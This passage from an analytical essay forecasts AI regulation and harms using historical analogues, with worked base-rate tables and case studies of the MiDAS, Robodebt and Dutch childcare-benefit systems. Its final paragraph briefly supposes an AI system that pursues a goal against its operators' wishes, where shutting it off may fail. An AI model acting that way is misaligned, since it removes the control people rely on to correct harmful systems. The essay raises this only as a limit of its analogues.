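The formula also fails when cases influence one another, as wars and technology laws do. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how comparisons with social media led lawmakers to extend content moderation and data protection rules to AI. The four cases aren't independent either, since the European Union restricted both crime forecasts about individuals and live facial recognition in a single law, the AI Act.

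Green and Armstrong's experiment is also some evidence against adding up similarity ratings. When they chose the outcome with the highest total rating across all the analogies for a conflict, they were right 39% of the time, compared with 46% when they used each expert's closest analogy. However, they measured only how often each method picked the right outcome, and a method that does worse at that could still give better probabilities.

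### A worked forecast

Consider the question "Will an AI system face a binding rule made for it within ten years of coming into wide use?" Suppose that any binding rule counts, even one city's, and that a rule already in force counts too. The table of dates then gives these outcomes:

- Credit scoring is a yes, because the 1970 law on credit files was already in force.
- Predictive policing is a yes, because Santa Cruz banned it about seven years after wide use.
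- Facial recognition is a yes, because San Francisco banned its use by city agencies about three years after.
- Social media is a no, because platforms had to comply with Britain's code about 12 years after.

With equal weights, the forecast is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4, or 75%. A forecaster thinking about chatbots might give social media triple weight, since both are consumer products that companies can tune for approval. The forecast then falls to (1 + 1 + 1 + 3 × 0) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 3), or 50%.

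The definition of a rule matters even more. If only a federal US law counts, credit scoring is the only case with a rule, since Congress appears to have passed no comparable law for the other three within ten years. The next table shows both versions. Rows that leave out one case weight the other three equally.

| Weights | Any binding rule | Federal US law only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 25% |
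| Social media tripled | 50% | 17% |
| Without credit scoring | 67% | 0% |
| Without predictive policing | 67% | 33% |
| Without facial recognition | 67% | 33% |
| Without social media | 100% | 33% |

The forecast ranges from 50% to 100% under one definition and from 0% to 33% under the other. Leaving out social media is the same as forecasting it from the other three technologies. A forecaster who did this would have been certain that social media would face a rule within ten years, and would have been wrong.

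Some of the coding is also debatable. The 1970 law covered credit files rather than scores, and if it doesn't count as a rule made for credit scoring, the 75% falls to 50%. Dating the wide use of social media to 2011 instead of 2009 would make Britain's code arrive just in time and raise the 75% to 100%. Even if the coding were certain and the cases were drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for three successes in four would run from about 19% to 99%.

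California passed a law specifically for the most advanced AI models in 2025, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. That meets the looser definition, so a base rate is no longer needed to forecast that outcome for these models. The base rate is more useful for a kind of AI product that no lawmaker has yet addressed. For such a product, it supports a guess of somewhat better than even odds that some jurisdiction will act within ten years, but it is little help in forecasting whether a national legislature will.

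### A check on benefit-fraud software

Automated benefit-fraud detection is a useful test because it wasn't one of the four cases and closely resembles the welfare office's system. Three governments have published unusually detailed figures on systems that went wrong.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to determine that unemployed people had committed fraud, with no staff member checking the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of the cases found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. The full review covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

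| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. The agency said that in most of them the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Cases that went to an investigator were reversed much less often, though they may have been different to begin with, and 44% is still a poor result for a safeguard. The 70% is a share of accusations, and nobody can convert it into a risk per claimant without a count of all the claims MiDAS processed.

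Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and relied on simple arithmetic. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their average income would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming.

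The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she said he did not owe.

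In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the authority's risk-scoring model, introduced in 2013, treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, awarding them an average of about €40,400 each. About a third of those victims had failed a quicker initial check, so an early count would have been far too low. The model wasn't responsible for every case, because officials also enforced the benefit rules harshly.

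The table compares the three systems with the pattern from the original four technologies.

| Pattern | Michigan | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough count only after wide use | Yes, 2017 | Yes, by 2021 | Yes, during the redress scheme |
| Worst harm to people with little power | Unemployed workers | Benefit recipients, many of them vulnerable | Parents on benefits, especially those without Dutch citizenship |
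| Binding rule made for the system within ten years | Yes, after about three | Unclear, since the court applied existing law | Narrowly no, if the EU's 2024 AI Act is the first |

The late measurement and the distribution of harm fit the forecast well. The forecast about rules is harder to score. Michigan's law bans penalties based on a discrepancy identified by a computer unless a person has examined the evidence. Both chambers passed it unanimously (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, 2016). If benefit-fraud software counts as one case, that law makes the case a yes and raises the 75% to 80%. If each government's system counts as a separate case, only one of the three is a clear yes.

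Redress took much longer than stopping the systems. Michigan's agency ended automatic fraud decisions in less than two years, before the legislature required it to (Associated Press, 2017). Australia ended Robodebt after just over four years. But the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, on top of A$112 million from the first settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that some payments won't begin until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started. The four original cases can't be used to forecast how long redress takes, because few of their victims have received any compensation.

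The check has the same flaw as the original table, because these three systems became famous for going wrong. It can test expectations about what follows a failure, but not about how often such software fails. A single success would also be weak support for the 75% forecast, since a forecast of 55% or 95% would also have rated that outcome more likely than not.

### Which cases help with which harms

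Credit scoring, predictive policing, facial recognition and the benefit-fraud software MiDAS are all useful for forecasting harms from automated decisions about individuals. A forecaster can reuse error rates from credit scoring for a model built on the same credit files. Predictive policing helps identify systems that will distort their own data, and facial recognition and MiDAS are reasons to expect human review to miss many errors.

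The most important difference is that a welfare office can gain from errors that would cost a lender money. Under Robodebt, for example, the Australian government collected hundreds of millions of dollars from its mistakes before it had to return the money.

Complexity could be another important difference. A judge can understand why averaging someone's income over a year produces false debts. If a model with thousands of inputs flags the same person, lawyers may need much longer to show what went wrong. A forecast based on the delays in Michigan and Australia could therefore be too short for newer systems.

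Social media is the main guide to harm from mass use of AI, particularly small average effects on adults and greater harm to vulnerable users. The comparison fails where a chatbot does something a feed can't, such as arguing with one person at length. Credit scoring and the police technologies add little here because their harms come from decisions an institution makes about someone.

None of the four cases helps to estimate the chance of catastrophe through loss of control. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that earlier technologies mostly amplified the power of people and institutions, while AI systems wield power themselves. This overstates the power of a credit score or a benefit-fraud model, which has an effect only if an institution acts on it. But the difference would be critical for an AI system that pursues a goal against its operators' wishes, because every remedy in the four cases depended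 on people being able to switch the system off or change the rules. The cases could still help forecast how governments will respond to smaller failures of control in which people keep that ability.
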